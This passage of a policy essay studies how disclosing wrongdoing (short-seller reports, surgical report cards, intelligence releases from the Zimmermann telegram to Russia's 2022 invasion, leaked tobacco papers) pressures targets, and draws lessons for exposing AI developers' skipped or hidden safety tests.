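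Brendel and Ryans (2021), in *Responding to Activist Short Sellers*, explain why investors believe short sellers who openly profit from bad news. A short seller with a record of accuracy can move prices further the next time, and one who lies risks lawsuits and prosecution. They also cite theory predicting that even short sellers with reputations to protect will sometimes publish false reports, and evidence that anonymous posters on message boards do so for quick profits. In reputation and legal risk, an anonymous leaker is more like the message-board posters than the established short sellers.

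*Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that companies accused of fraud were more likely to correct their accounts, change auditors, face a class-action lawsuit or lose their stock-exchange listing if more short selling had taken place before the accusation. People who risked more money on an accusation apparently had better grounds for it, but few people who disclose AI test results can make such a bet.

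Brendel and Ryans collected 351 of the reports from 1996 to 2018 and found that companies responded publicly to only 31 per cent. Companies denied the claims after 28 per cent of the reports, gave investors more information after 12 per cent, sued or threatened to sue after 6 per cent, and opened an internal investigation after 4 per cent. Some responded in more than one way. Of the quarter of companies with the worst share-price reactions, 52 per cent responded, compared with 24 per cent of the rest.

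Companies that stayed silent also suffered smaller price falls and fewer bad outcomes later. But companies facing weak accusations had little reason to reply, so this doesn't show that silence is the best defence. Companies that opened investigations were more likely to lose their listing or face action from the US financial regulator. The investigations probably didn't cause this, because serious accusations are more likely to lead to both investigations and punishment.

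These studies mainly measure what investors believed and what happened to the companies, and provide less evidence about whether managers behaved better. A short seller can count a campaign as a success even if the company changes nothing. The method also depends on a daily share price. If a developer has no publicly traded shares, investors may not revalue it until its next funding round, so an accusation takes longer to hurt it financially.

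### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

Publishing results regularly can change behaviour in ways the discloser didn't intend. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards showing how many patients died after heart surgery at each hospital or under each surgeon. The report cards were meant to help patients choose and to encourage poor performers to improve. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove and colleagues, 2003) compared these states with others, using national records of patients in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people.

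Dranove and colleagues found that the report cards improved the matching of patients to hospitals, but also led doctors and hospitals to favour healthier patients for surgery. On balance, care became more expensive and patients' health worsened, especially among the sickest. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done harm, at least in the short run.

A surgeon's published results can improve while patients do worse. Suppose a surgeon has 90 low-risk patients, each with a 1 per cent chance of dying from an operation, and 10 high-risk patients, each with a 15 per cent chance. If he operates on all 100, the expected number of deaths is 2.4, which gives a published death rate of 2.4 per cent. If he turns away the high-risk patients, his published rate falls to 1 per cent. But if a quarter of those he turns away would die without the operation, the expected number of deaths among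 the original 100 rises to 3.4.

The publisher of figures on surgeons' results can adjust them for how ill the patients are, but a surgeon examining a patient will notice things the adjustment misses. AI developers have a similar advantage over outside evaluators, since they know best where their models are weak. A developer that expects every test result to become public might stop running its most demanding tests, or give access only to evaluators whose tests its models tend to pass. Its published record would then improve, but it would learn less about its models.

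The face-analysis products did get better at the task auditors measured, but the surgeons could improve their figures without operating any better. A discloser can limit this by reporting the patients a surgeon refused, or the tests a developer declined to run, alongside the results.

### The disclosure dilemma

Governments often choose not to expose violations they know about. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Secrets in Global Governance*, attribute much of this silence to the disclosure dilemma, in which publishing the evidence can reveal intelligence sources or commercial secrets. They find this dilemma in disputes over nuclear weapons, trade, war crimes and foreign investment.

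A government faces a dilemma when disclosure would incriminate a violator but also cause harm by leading others to change their behaviour in response to what they have learned. Carnegie and Carson, in a draft chapter of the book, call this harm adaptation costs. For example, a target may switch to a different telephone line after reading a transcript of its calls, or move a factory underground after seeing a satellite picture of it.

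In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicising this information would help other countries stop and punish Pakistan, but they kept it secret. In the 1990s the US government helped pay for a war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but refused to hand over intelligence linking senior leaders to the atrocities. The chief prosecutor complained of being unable to bring indictments without such evidence.

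Disclosure doesn't always make a target much harder to monitor. The target may lack the money or skill to adapt, or may already know how the discloser is watching it. But disclosure can set back an outside evaluator of AI models considerably. If she publishes her exact test questions, the developer can train its next model to pass them, and she has to write new ones. An employee who releases a document that only six people have seen may not be able to release another.

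*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) tested whether secrecy can help, using the case of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The study drew on new data on the intelligence governments gave the IAEA and a survey of all known cases in which states had sought nuclear weapons. It found that after the IAEA became better at protecting this intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

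The fall in suspected facilities is more striking than it may seem, because more intelligence could easily have raised more suspicions. It is still difficult to attribute the fall to secrecy alone. The reforms were not random, and governments that had become more worried about nuclear weapons might have both supported them and put more pressure on violators. Better concealment would also reduce the count, since it includes only facilities that somebody has noticed. The increase in intelligence sharing follows more directly from the reforms than the fall in facilities does.

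### When exposure encourages others to cheat

Governments also keep violations quiet for reasons other than fear for their sources. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson argue that publicity can weaken the rule that was broken, in two ways they call pessimism and threat.

Countries grow pessimistic when they find out that many others are cheating. They had expected a violation to damage their reputations, but now think other countries care less about the rule. Sociologists noticed long ago that people often follow a rule because they overestimate how many others follow it.

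Suppose, for example, that skipping a promised safety test saves an AI developer $20 million but damages its reputation. The damage is worth $30 million if every other developer keeps the promise, and falls in proportion as more of them break it. If the developer thinks 90 per cent of the others keep the promise, it expects skipping the test to do $27 million of damage, so it runs the test. If a leak shows that only half do, the expected damage drops to $15 million and the developer skips the test. The next developer then expects even less damage from skipping its own.

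The effect depends on what people believed beforehand. Carnegie and Carson note that publicity will have little of this effect if everyone already assumes violations are common. By the same reasoning, publishing the true figure should strengthen the rule if people had thought cheating was more common than it is.

The threat mechanism requires only one violation, if it endangers another state. A country that discovers its neighbour is building a nuclear weapon may want one too, whatever other countries are doing. Violations of human rights agreements seldom have this effect, because they rarely put other states at risk.

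This distinction helps explain why exposure could improve the face-analysis products without tempting competitors to copy the fault. Microsoft perhaps gained some customers from IBM's errors on darker-skinned women, but nothing else. But a developer that skips a safety test may release its model sooner and take business from its competitors, so they have a reason to copy it, as players in the experimental race tended to do.

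Carnegie and Carson modelled how an enforcer, such as the United States, decides whether to reveal a violation that it alone has discovered. The violator may have a large or small interest in continuing, and the enforcer may be able to punish it heavily or only lightly. If the enforcer reveals the violation, the violator can back down or accept the punishment. A third state, which learns of the violation only through the enforcer, then decides whether to break the rule itself. The enforcer does best to reveal violations it can reverse, and to hide those it can't if publicity would lead other states to break the rule too.

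Carnegie and Carson compared this prediction with declassified American documents on nuclear programmes. US leaders concealed violations when they believed that a country's progress was irreversible and would prompt others to break the rules. Otherwise they shared what they knew, to reassure other states and organise punishment. These case studies show how American officials reasoned, but they can't be used to measure how often exposure leads to further violations. Carnegie and Carson also warn that frequent concealment can damage confidence that anyone is enforcing the rules.

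### Cases that never enter the data

If enforcers reveal mainly the violations that they can reverse, the public record will make exposure look more effective than it is. Suppose an enforcer discovers 100 violations. In 40 cases it has strong leverage, and exposure would reverse 30 of them. In the other 60 it has little leverage, and exposure would reverse only 6. If it reveals only the first 40, researchers will calculate a success rate of 75 per cent, whereas the rate for all 100 would be 36 per cent.

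Short sellers also choose targets whose share price they expect to fall, so some of the decline might have happened without their reports, although a sharp drop on the day of publication is harder to explain this way. Similarly, a journalist or employee who picks the AI developer most likely to give in will have more success than someone who picks a stubborn one.

Selection can also hide a real effect. If security researchers publish mainly the flaws that software makers have neglected, those makers may still patch more slowly than makers whose flaws stayed secret, even if publication sped them up. A simple comparison would then make publication appear to have no effect, or even to delay repairs.

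Many cases leave no public trace. A government may keep what it knows secret for decades, as the United States did with some nuclear intelligence, and historians can study it only if the government declassifies it. A private warning that succeeds may also leave no record, because the target changes its behaviour and neither side mentions the warning. Researchers who count only published disclosures miss the secrets that nobody used and the private threats that worked. For AI developers, a fairer count would start with everything evaluators found, including what they reported only to the company.

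### Publishing or reporting in confidence

Someone who learns of a violation can often report it to an institution that can act on it, rather than publish it or keep quiet. Carnegie and Carson compare such an institution to a bank vault. It can examine sensitive evidence and respond to the violation without showing the evidence to everyone else.

The main advantage of reporting in confidence is that the source can keep doing it. Suppose an employee has one finding about a developer now and expects to have five more over the next few years. If she publishes the first, there is a 60 per cent chance that the developer changes course, but she is identified and learns nothing more. If she reports in confidence, each finding has only a 30 per cent chance of success, but she can report all six. She can then expect 1.8 changes, compared with 0.6 from publishing.

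Whether confidential reporting changes the developer's behaviour more than publishing does depends on the power of the institution that receives the reports. If it can rarely compel the developer to act, and each confidential report has a 5 per cent chance of success, six reports produce 0.3 changes on average, which is fewer than publishing would. At 10 per cent, both options produce an average of 0.6 changes. Confidential reporting also limits the spread of pessimism and keeps dangerous technical details from people who might misuse them.

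A confidential channel, however, doesn't reach the customers and investors whose reactions gave short sellers their influence. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the institution investigated a report or ignored it. Carnegie and Carson add that confidential systems give well-informed states a quiet form of power, since those states decide which violations the institution learns about. A large AI developer could likewise use such a channel to report its competitors' failures but not its own.

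CERT combines the two approaches when it handles software flaws. It tells the maker privately first, and the maker knows that the public will find out later. An AI testing institute without regulatory powers could do the same, which would give developers some reason to act on its private findings. It would need the developers' agreement in advance, because they could otherwise respond to the first publication by ending the institute's access to their unreleased models.

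## Case histories from diplomacy

Governments often keep quiet about violations they discover, for fear of losing a source or encouraging others to cheat. Since about 2010, however, Israel has increasingly published intelligence on its adversaries, at times daily. Riemer and Sobelman, who both served in Israeli military intelligence, based their theory of coercive disclosure on this practice. The theory explains how publishing a secret can make an adversary change course, and why the adversary often doesn't.

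### How publication puts pressure on a target

In 2011, Israeli officials gave The Washington Post a detailed map of 950 Hizballah installations in southern Lebanon, information an army normally saves for a war. Israel would have bombed many of them if war had broken out that day. By releasing the map, it gave up some of its military advantage to make a war less likely. The army had published a smaller map the year before, and some people in the defence establishment asked the general responsible how he could publish "such hard-earned targets".

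A map like this contains no demand or explicit threat, but Riemer and Sobelman call it an "informational threat". The target learns that someone is watching, and if the discloser has struck first in the past, the target may expect an attack. The discloser can also publish a little at a time, so that the harm to the target grows the longer it holds out. Clandestine groups are especially vulnerable, because they need secrecy to survive and their members may start to suspect one another.

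In their later article, Riemer and Sobelman describe how a discloser can also mobilise audiences at home and abroad, and lead other governments to change their policies towards the target. But a determined target can replace an exposed site or agent, and one that doesn't need outsiders' goodwill can ignore their disapproval. Riemer and Sobelman think disclosure is often not enough by itself, and expect it to achieve more alongside credible threats and military force. Combining them makes successes hard to interpret, because a target that gives way may be responding to the force.

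For each case below, it helps to ask what the discloser withheld, who believed the disclosure and why, what the target did, and what else could explain the outcome.

### The Zimmermann telegram, 1917

On 16 January 1917 Arthur Zimmermann, Germany's foreign minister, sent coded instructions for his envoy in Mexico. Germany was about to begin unrestricted submarine warfare and knew this might bring the United States into the First World War. If it did, the envoy was to offer Mexico an alliance, money and German support for recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

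Britain had cut Germany's transatlantic cables, so Zimmermann sent the message to Washington through the American government's cable, which passed through London. Codebreakers in Room 40 of the British Admiralty read it there. *The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in a journal of the US National Security Agency, describes the difficulties they faced in using it. They had to hide from Germany that Britain had broken its codes, and from the Americans that Britain was reading their diplomatic traffic. The decoded text also had gaps, which could have made the Americans doubt it.

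Captain Reginald Hall, who ran Room 40, solved all these problems by obtaining a second version of the telegram. The German embassy in Washington had forwarded it to Mexico City in an older code, and Hall got a copy through a contact in the telegraph office there. The British could read almost all of this version. Its date and heading differed from the original's, so the Germans would look for a leak in Mexico. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001*, Britain was prepared to "sacrifice" the older code to bring the United States into the war. While the Foreign Office hesitated, Hall gave the telegram to an American intelligence officer in London without waiting for permission (The Washington Times, 2012).

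Britain held the telegram back for more than two weeks in case the submarine campaign alone brought the Americans into the war. It then gave the text to the US ambassador, Walter Page, who suggested in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State* that the US government could probably find its own copy at the Washington cable office. When the story appeared in American newspapers on 1 March, some members of Congress claimed that one of the warring countries had supplied the message. The State Department asked in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Page)* for someone in the London embassy to decode the Washington copy personally. Edward Bell of the embassy did this, according to DocsTeach's *Decode Worksheet for the Zimmermann Telegram*. President Wilson could then truthfully say that his own people had obtained and deciphered the telegram, although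 Britain had provided the key.

Zimmermann himself removed the remaining doubt about the telegram two days after publication. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers Zimmermann Telegram* quotes him as saying, "I cannot deny it. It is true." Many Americans would have believed him if he had called it a British forgery.

The German government investigated and blamed an unknown traitor. Its report of 4 April, printed in the National Security Agency's journal, shows how well the cover story worked. The investigators knew that twelve officials at the Washington embassy had access to the codes and that nobody had changed the combination of the code cabinet since 1902. They thought it unlikely that the Americans had the code, partly because the published version left out the telegram's serial number and the instruction to "decipher yourself". They reasoned that the Americans would have printed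 these details, had they known them, to make the text more believable. The German envoy in Mexico had come closer to the truth in a cable of 1 March, in which he suggested either a leak in the United States or a compromised code. The cable survives in *Zimmermann Telegrams* (1917) among President Wilson's papers.

Like Grossman's buyers, the investigators assumed that a discloser shows everything that would help its case. They overlooked that a discloser may give up some credibility to protect a source. An AI developer looking for a leaker could make a similar mistake and suspect the people who had access to the published page, when the discloser had seen a whole database.

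Congress declared war on 6 April, five weeks after the story appeared. Riemer and Sobelman write that publication prompted the American intervention, but historians disagree about how much it mattered. The historian Thomas Boghardt found that the uproar was brief and changed few minds about going to war, according to Ehrman's (2013) review of his book *The Zimmermann Telegram*. In Boghardt's account, Wilson asked for war because of the submarine campaign. A middle position, published in the National Security Agency's journal, is that the telegram greatly hastened a war that would probably have come anyway.

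The order of events supports Boghardt's view. The United States had broken off relations with Germany on 3 February, before Wilson saw the telegram. Britain had also tried a similar disclosure in 1915. Its soldiers found German reports on sabotage in an American journalist's briefcase, and Britain leaked them to the American press in the hope of drawing the United States into the war, according to Prologue Magazine. The United States stayed neutral for another year and a half. The comparison is rough, because a plan to give away three American states was more alarming than those reports, but it suggests that exposure worked in 1917 partly because submarine attacks had already brought the United States close to war.

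Exposure also did not force Germany to give up a promising plan. In early February Germany had told its envoy to propose the alliance at once, without waiting for war. Mexico refused, as the British government's historians note in *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017). Britain had always aimed to change America's behaviour, not Germany's.

Ten years after Hall gave up an old code to help win a world war, a British government was much less careful with a better source. In 1927 police raided the Soviet trade mission in London and found little. To justify the raid, Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin and his ministers quoted decoded Soviet telegrams in Parliament. The Soviet government changed its codes. Dylan and Maguire (2022), in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, report that the new codes and the expulsion of the trade delegation greatly reduced Britain's ability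 to read high-grade Soviet diplomatic messages for two decades.

### Missiles in Cuba, 1962, and weapons in Iraq, 2003

In October 1962 President Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba. He had already shared intelligence with allies. At the United Nations, the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, displayed photographs from U-2 spy planes to rebut Soviet denials. Dylan and Maguire describe the presentation as an attempt to win over world opinion, and not only allied governments, to the American naval "quarantine" of Cuba. The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles while facing the quarantine and the threat of an attack, and after the American government promised to remove missiles from Turkey, a concession it kept from the public. The photographs probably did more to justify the quarantine than to cause the withdrawal. They were persuasive because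 they showed large objects in known places, and the Soviet Union could offer no innocent explanation for them.

Forty years later the American and British governments tried to make a similar case against Iraq by publishing their intelligence agencies' judgements about Saddam Hussein's alleged weapons of mass destruction and supposed links to al-Qaeda. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the intelligence to the UN Security Council with CIA director George Tenet sitting behind him, which signalled that the agencies endorsed the claims.

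Powell's evidence was weaker than the evidence in 1962, and the audience could not easily see this. A photograph of a missile needs little explanation, but the meaning of a photograph of a building that might contain a weapons laboratory depends almost entirely on what the analyst says about it. Listeners could judge how confident Powell was, but they could not judge his sources. The presentation also drew on the prestige of secret information, which impressed volunteers in the experiments with papers marked secret.

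Iraq had no convincing way to reply. It could deny having the weapons, but a guilty government would have done the same, and it couldn't prove that it had nothing hidden. The untested developers in Dye's problem had the same difficulty. Iraq also couldn't comply by giving up weapons it didn't have. An AI developer falsely accused of hiding a test result faces a milder version of this problem. It can't publish a result that doesn't exist, but an outside evaluator with access to its full records could clear it, if people trusted the evaluator and waited for the findings.

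The two governments convinced enough legislators to win approval for war. The US Congress authorised force in October 2002, and the British House of Commons voted for war in March 2003. It is uncertain how many votes depended on the intelligence, because some legislators would have supported their leaders anyway. Foreign governments with less reason to go along were harder to persuade. The Bush administration used the intelligence to lobby the French president, Jacques Chirac, and the Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, but persuaded neither. French intelligence officers doubted the assumptions behind the American and British case.

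After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of such weapons. Dylan and Maguire call the public use of the intelligence exaggerated and inaccurate. They distinguish three kinds of intelligence that a government may publish: intelligence it believes and produced for its own decisions, intelligence it gathered or spun mainly to influence outsiders, and intelligence it made up. An audience may struggle to tell them apart because the same official can present all three.

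The mistake about Iraq did lasting damage to American credibility, and much of that damage affected later officials. Allies doubted their correct warnings about Ukraine in 2021 partly because of Iraq, and Russian officials repeatedly cited Iraq to discredit the warnings. Similarly, if a government AI institute exaggerates one model's dangers, the public may discount a sound warning from the same institute years later, when different people work there.

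### Hizballah's missile sites and Iran's nuclear archive

Israel's campaign against missile production in Lebanon began in 2017, more than a year before Netanyahu showed his map of Beirut at the United Nations. The head of Israeli military intelligence said in a public lecture that Iran was setting up factories for precise weapons in Lebanon and that Israel could not remain indifferent. News reports of a possible Israeli strike followed, and fear of war peaked during an Israeli military exercise that September. Later that month the chief of staff, Gadi Eizenkot, said that no precision capability in Lebanon threatened Israel's strategic assets. Riemer and Sobelman infer that work on the missiles had stalled or at least posed no immediate danger. By early 2018, however, the missiles were in the news again.

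Netanyahu's speech in September 2018 was more specific. He gave the locations of three sites without saying how Israel had found them. Hizballah then moved its work elsewhere. Israel went on publishing intelligence about the project and used the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, to press the Lebanese government to hold Hizballah accountable.

The theory explains this result fairly well. Hizballah was determined and cared little about criticism at the United Nations. It also had reason to doubt that Israel would bomb the sites on the map, because it had threatened severe punishment for any attack in Lebanon, and Israel had so far relied on diplomacy and disclosure there. The exposure therefore left Hizballah with the burden of moving three workshops, which a group will usually accept if it can find new premises in a few days or weeks.

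In Syria, by contrast, Israel had bombed military targets regularly since 2013, so its disclosures there were backed by a threat it had already carried out many times. In March 2019 it published "The Golan File", with photographs of the leaders of a secret Hizballah network near the Israeli border, surveillance footage and maps. Israel wanted to show the leaders that they were open to attack, and to embarrass Russia, which had promised to keep Iran and Hizballah 50 to 60 miles from the border. Syria would be a good test of whether disclosure works better when backed by force, but Riemer and Sobelman, writing a few months after the release, describe Israel's aims and not how the network responded.

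The disclosures about Iran's nuclear programme had a different purpose. In January 2018 Israeli agents stole thousands of documents, photographs and videos from an archive in Tehran, and Netanyahu presented them to the public that spring. Iran presumably knew by then that the files were gone, so publishing them did Israel less harm than revealing a live source would have. Israel also had a receptive audience in the Trump White House. Dylan and Maguire describe how Israel used intelligence to lobby it against the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear work. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May, but he had attacked it since his election campaign. The archive may have helped him justify a decision he wanted to make anyway.

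In the same September speech at the United Nations, Netanyahu showed photographs of what he called a "secret atomic warehouse" in a Tehran suburb. Riemer and Sobelman think this may have given the International Atomic Energy Agency an extra reason to inspect the site, where it reportedly found incriminating evidence. Netanyahu had named a specific place that the agency had the right to enter. Revelations about AI developers seldom identify specific evidence that an outside body has the right to examine. A whistleblower who tells a regulator which log or test record to request comes close, if the regulator has the power to demand it.

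Turkey took the opposite approach after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in October 2018, and held back its best evidence, a recording of the killing. Its intelligence service shared a translated transcript with other services, and in December CNN published parts of it, obtained from a non-Turkish source who had seen the translation. Riemer and Sobelman, who analyse the affair as a campaign to pressure both Saudi Arabia and the United States, noted that Turkey had still not released the audio. Holding it back preserved some of Turkey's leverage, because more could still come out, and foreign officials who had seen the transcript could confirm the story independently. Saudi Arabia first denied the killing and later admitted it. However, Khashoggi had visibly entered the Saudi consulate and not come out, so the denial would have been hard to sustain even without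 a recording. In February 2021 the US government published its judgement that the Saudi state was responsible, and the crown prince kept his power.

### Russia's plans for Ukraine, 2021–22

In mid-October 2021 President Biden's advisers told him that Russia was preparing to attack Ukraine from several directions, seize Kyiv within days and replace President Volodymyr Zelensky. They relied on intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, traces how the administration used this intelligence, at first in private. Biden shared some of it with the British, French, German and Italian leaders at the end of October. In early November the CIA director, William Burns, went to Moscow and told President Vladimir Putin by telephone what the consequences of an invasion would be.

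The first public release, on 3 December, was a plant in Pozen's sense. Officials anonymously gave The Washington Post a declassified document and a map with satellite photographs. They said Russia might use up to 100 battalion-sized groups, 50 of which were already in position. By January the releases were more frequent and more specific. Officials said Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack on Russian speakers in eastern Ukraine, identified four Ukrainian officials who were allegedly working for Russia, and reported that Russian forces were stockpiling blood near the border.

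The government consistently withheld its sources. A team of officials proposed what to publish, and intelligence experts decided which parts were safe to release. Outsiders could check the satellite images, but according to Dylan and Maguire, most of the other releases were summaries from which officials had removed anything sensitive, leaving almost nothing that an outsider could test.

The administration had several aims, and the disclosures succeeded to different degrees in each.

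### Deterring the invasion

Deterrence failed when Putin invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Burns had left Moscow in November believing that Putin had made up his mind. In Jones's account, Putin expected domestic politics to distract France and Germany, counted on Europe's need for Russian oil and gas, and had built up financial reserves to withstand sanctions. He was determined and believed that he could bear outside pressure, and Riemer and Sobelman expect coercive disclosure to fail under those conditions. Biden was also resolved to keep American forces out of a direct conflict, so the threat behind the disclosures was mainly economic.

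The warnings could even have made it harder for Putin to stop. Dylan and Maguire ask whether he could have backed down without losing face once other governments had announced his plans. Zelensky and his advisers feared that the American predictions might help to start a war. Nobody has shown that they did. If Burns was right about November, Putin made his decision before the first public release.

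Publicity may at least have delayed the attack. On 10 February American agencies expected it around 16 or 17 February, and it came a week later. But the delay has at least two other possible explanations. Journalists learned of a Western intelligence report that China had asked Russia to wait until after the Beijing Winter Olympics, and American intelligence indicated that Putin's circle was still working out when its forces would be ready. Dylan and Maguire leave the question of whether the disclosures disrupted Russian plans at all to future historians with Russian sources.

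### Spoiling the staged pretexts

Supporters of the disclosures often make the narrower claim that Russia abandoned its staged pretexts for war because the United States had exposed them. The best example is from 3 February, when the State Department said that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian massacre, with corpses and actors playing the mourners. The British government said that its own analysis had reached the same conclusion. The timing also mattered, because the Russian parliament was about to consider recognising the separatist regions of eastern Ukraine as independent.

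The elaborate film does not seem to have appeared. That fits the claim, but it would also fit if the plan had been one option among several, and Dylan and Maguire describe it as an operation that the Kremlin was allegedly weighing. Suppose that Russia would have used only one in four of the pretexts it considered. Someone who starts out thinking it equally likely that exposure always stops such a plan and that it makes no difference should then put the chance that it stops them at

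1 / (1 + 0.75) = 0.57

after no video appears. The missing video is therefore only slight evidence that exposure worked. It would also be missing if the intelligence was wrong, which would lower the figure further.

Russia's other behaviour counts against the strong version of the claim. It kept accusing Ukraine of genocide and producing evidence of Ukrainian provocations that open-source investigators quickly exposed as forged. If American disclosures had convinced the Kremlin that pretexts no longer worked, it would probably have stopped making them. It may instead have dropped the exposed pretext and used cruder ones, much as Hizballah moved to new sites.

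The evidence is stronger that exposure made the pretexts less persuasive. By mid-February the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, was calling the story of a genocide in eastern Ukraine "ridiculous". Dylan and Maguire suggest that the earlier warnings may have made people more alert to Russian methods, though independent analysts needed little help from governments once the forgeries appeared. So exposure may have weakened the pretexts without stopping Russia from staging them. To show that it also stopped one, historians would need a Russian order to make the film and a later order that cancelled it and gave a reason.

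### Uniting the allies

Only one of the four leaders Biden briefed in October, the British prime minister, found an invasion plausible. In mid-November Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed the ambassadors of NATO's 30 members. The British, Canadian and Baltic ambassadors agreed with her. French and German officials questioned Russia's reasons for invading and said that it would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the troops it had in place. Their objection was reasonable and in a sense correct, but Russia could still invade even if doing so was a bad idea.

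The sceptics asked for more proof and received some, but the United States traditionally doesn't share all its raw intelligence. France and Germany remained unconvinced. French officials also suspected American and British motives. Dylan and Maguire point out that the two governments were trying to influence France, though this didn't make their intelligence less accurate. General Eric Vidaud, the head of French military intelligence, later lost his job over the failure to foresee the invasion.

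After about a month of briefings, the allies agreed to start planning in case the intelligence was right, whatever each of them thought of it. This agreement was probably the campaign's clearest success. The United States no longer had to convince anyone that Russia would invade, only that being unprepared would be worse than spending a few months on planning. A regulator that doubts a leaked account of a developer's plans could likewise draft its response while it checks whether the account is true.

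The effect of the later public releases on the allies is harder to establish. In December Scholz's new government seemed to want a fresh start with Russia. By mid-February, when disclosures were coming almost daily, he was warning of "serious consequences" if Russia invaded. But he still wouldn't send lethal weapons to Ukraine, or publicly threaten to cancel the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline, until Russia recognised the breakaway regions and attacked. The disclosures probably made Western governments quicker to act once the invasion began, but the invasion itself overcame most of the resistance to stronger measures.

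### Informing the public

The Ukrainians, who were most at risk, had the strongest reasons both to want the information and to doubt it. Zelensky thought the early warnings were too vague and worried that a public alarm would wreck the economy. He also feared that mobilising the army would let Putin accuse Ukraine of provoking a fight. On 12 January Burns gave him details, including a Russian plan to capture an airport at Hostomel, near Kyiv, and fly in troops. Ukrainian military intelligence largely shared the American view and prepared for the worst, although some doubt remained. Zelensky still resisted calling publicly for mobilisation. His case shows that people can take a warning seriously in private and have good reasons to play it down in public, so outsiders can't always tell from their statements whether they believe the discloser.

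For people further away, the warnings established in advance who would be to blame. As the invasion began, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service called the attack "long planned, unprovoked, cruel aggression". Dylan and Maguire judge that anyone willing to listen could see that Moscow was saying one thing and doing another. They don't measure this with surveys, though, and commercial satellites and mobile-phone videos also showed the Russian build-up.

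Some of the strongest criticism at the time concerned the missing evidence. When the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, described the alleged massacre video, Matthew Lee of the Associated Press asked him where the declassified information was. Price replied that he had just delivered it, and Lee objected that Price had only made a series of allegations. Lee was right that Price had given him no evidence, whatever intelligence lay behind the claims. American officials also told NBC News in April 2022 that, to deter Russia, they had sometimes released intelligence in which they had low confidence, such as a warning that Russia might use chemical weapons in Ukraine. That may be defensible if the aim is to prevent an atrocity, but people who learn of it have less reason to believe the next warning.

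Former intelligence officers worried about the sources. Burton Gerber, once the CIA's chief in Moscow, said that Putin might be planting false threats for the Americans to find, and that "our side has said too much". Jones shares part of this concern. He argues that each release, however carefully edited, identifies a person or organisation that the United States is watching, who can then take precautions. He expects governments to keep using public disclosure but doubts that it will become normal practice.

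Jones concludes that American intelligence sharing was particularly successful overall, but his verdict also covers the warnings that moved American policymakers, the reassurance of NATO allies and battlefield help for Ukrainian forces. He acknowledges that public disclosure has limits as a deterrent. He also relies on Western sources, so he can show what the Americans intended much better than how the Kremlin interpreted their actions.

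### What the cases share

People usually had more to go on than the discloser's word. Zimmermann admitted that his telegram was genuine, photographs showed the missiles in Cuba, and inspectors could visit the warehouse in Tehran. Russia's invasion eventually confirmed the warnings about Ukraine. People who accepted the American and British case before the Iraq war relied much more on the authority of the two governments. AI developers produce less outside evidence of what they are doing. For example, a satellite image can show a new data centre but not a decision to skip a safety test.

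Exposed targets also tended to change only the detail that had become public and keep their aim. Hizballah moved its workshops, and Russia went on inventing pretexts. The main exception is the Soviet withdrawal of missiles from Cuba, which also involved a naval blockade and a secret bargain. These cases may understate how much exposure would change a company's behaviour, because few companies can defy outsiders as Hizballah and the Russian government could. But a company can also change only what leaked, for example by rewriting a memo while keeping the release date.

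Allies and neutral governments responded more than targets did, especially when they already leaned towards the discloser or when the target's own actions forced them to choose. American opinion had turned against Germany before the Zimmermann telegram, and Trump disliked the Iran agreement before he saw the nuclear archive. Disclosure gave these audiences a reason, or an occasion, to do what they were already close to doing. Briefings did not change France's position in 2003 because it was not close to supporting a war in Iraq.

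### Why these cases became famous

Historians and journalists remember these disclosures largely because of the events around them, so the six cases are a poor sample. Three of them preceded wars. If the United States had stayed out of the First World War, the Zimmermann telegram might be as obscure as the sabotage reports that Britain leaked in 1915. People might also credit those reports with causing a war if they had appeared a month before one was declared.

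The sample also leaves out governments that decided to say nothing. The Truman administration knew that Soviet pilots were fighting in the Korean War but chose not to reveal it. Dylan and Maguire report that in 2014 senior intelligence officials stopped the Obama administration from publishing what it knew about Russian forces in Ukraine. Private warnings are also under-represented. The CIA sometimes sent its deputy director, John McLaughlin, to Moscow with messages based on classified intelligence, to let the Russians know what the Americans knew.

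Preventing an attack can make the intelligence that predicted it look wrong. In 1961 British intelligence believed that Iraq was about to attack Kuwait, which had just become independent, and Britain sent troops to defend it. The attack never came, so the British assessment looked wrong, even though the troops may have deterred Iraq.

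## Case histories from business

Companies are easier to pressure than Hizballah or the Russian government because they need customers, investors and often a licence to sell, and because courts can order them to hand over their files. The disclosers in the four cases below were a law-firm employee with copied papers, a university team with measuring equipment, a short seller and a product manager. Like the diplomatic cases, these four are famous because of what followed, but their dates help separate the effect of publicity from that of legal power.

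### The Brown & Williamson papers, 1994

In April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. On 12 May a box containing 4,000 pages of internal papers from one of those companies, Brown & Williamson, reached Stanton Glantz, a medical professor and anti-smoking campaigner at the University of California, San Francisco. Glantz recalled in *Stubbing out the truth* (1996) that the only return address was "Mr Butts". A paralegal named Merrell Williams had copied the papers while working for a law firm that the company employed.

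In a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel wrote that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The box also held notes by lawyers who had rewritten scientific documents and memos about a campaign to win favourable stories from journalists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Activist's Battles Highlight Cigarette Firms' Firepower* (1996).

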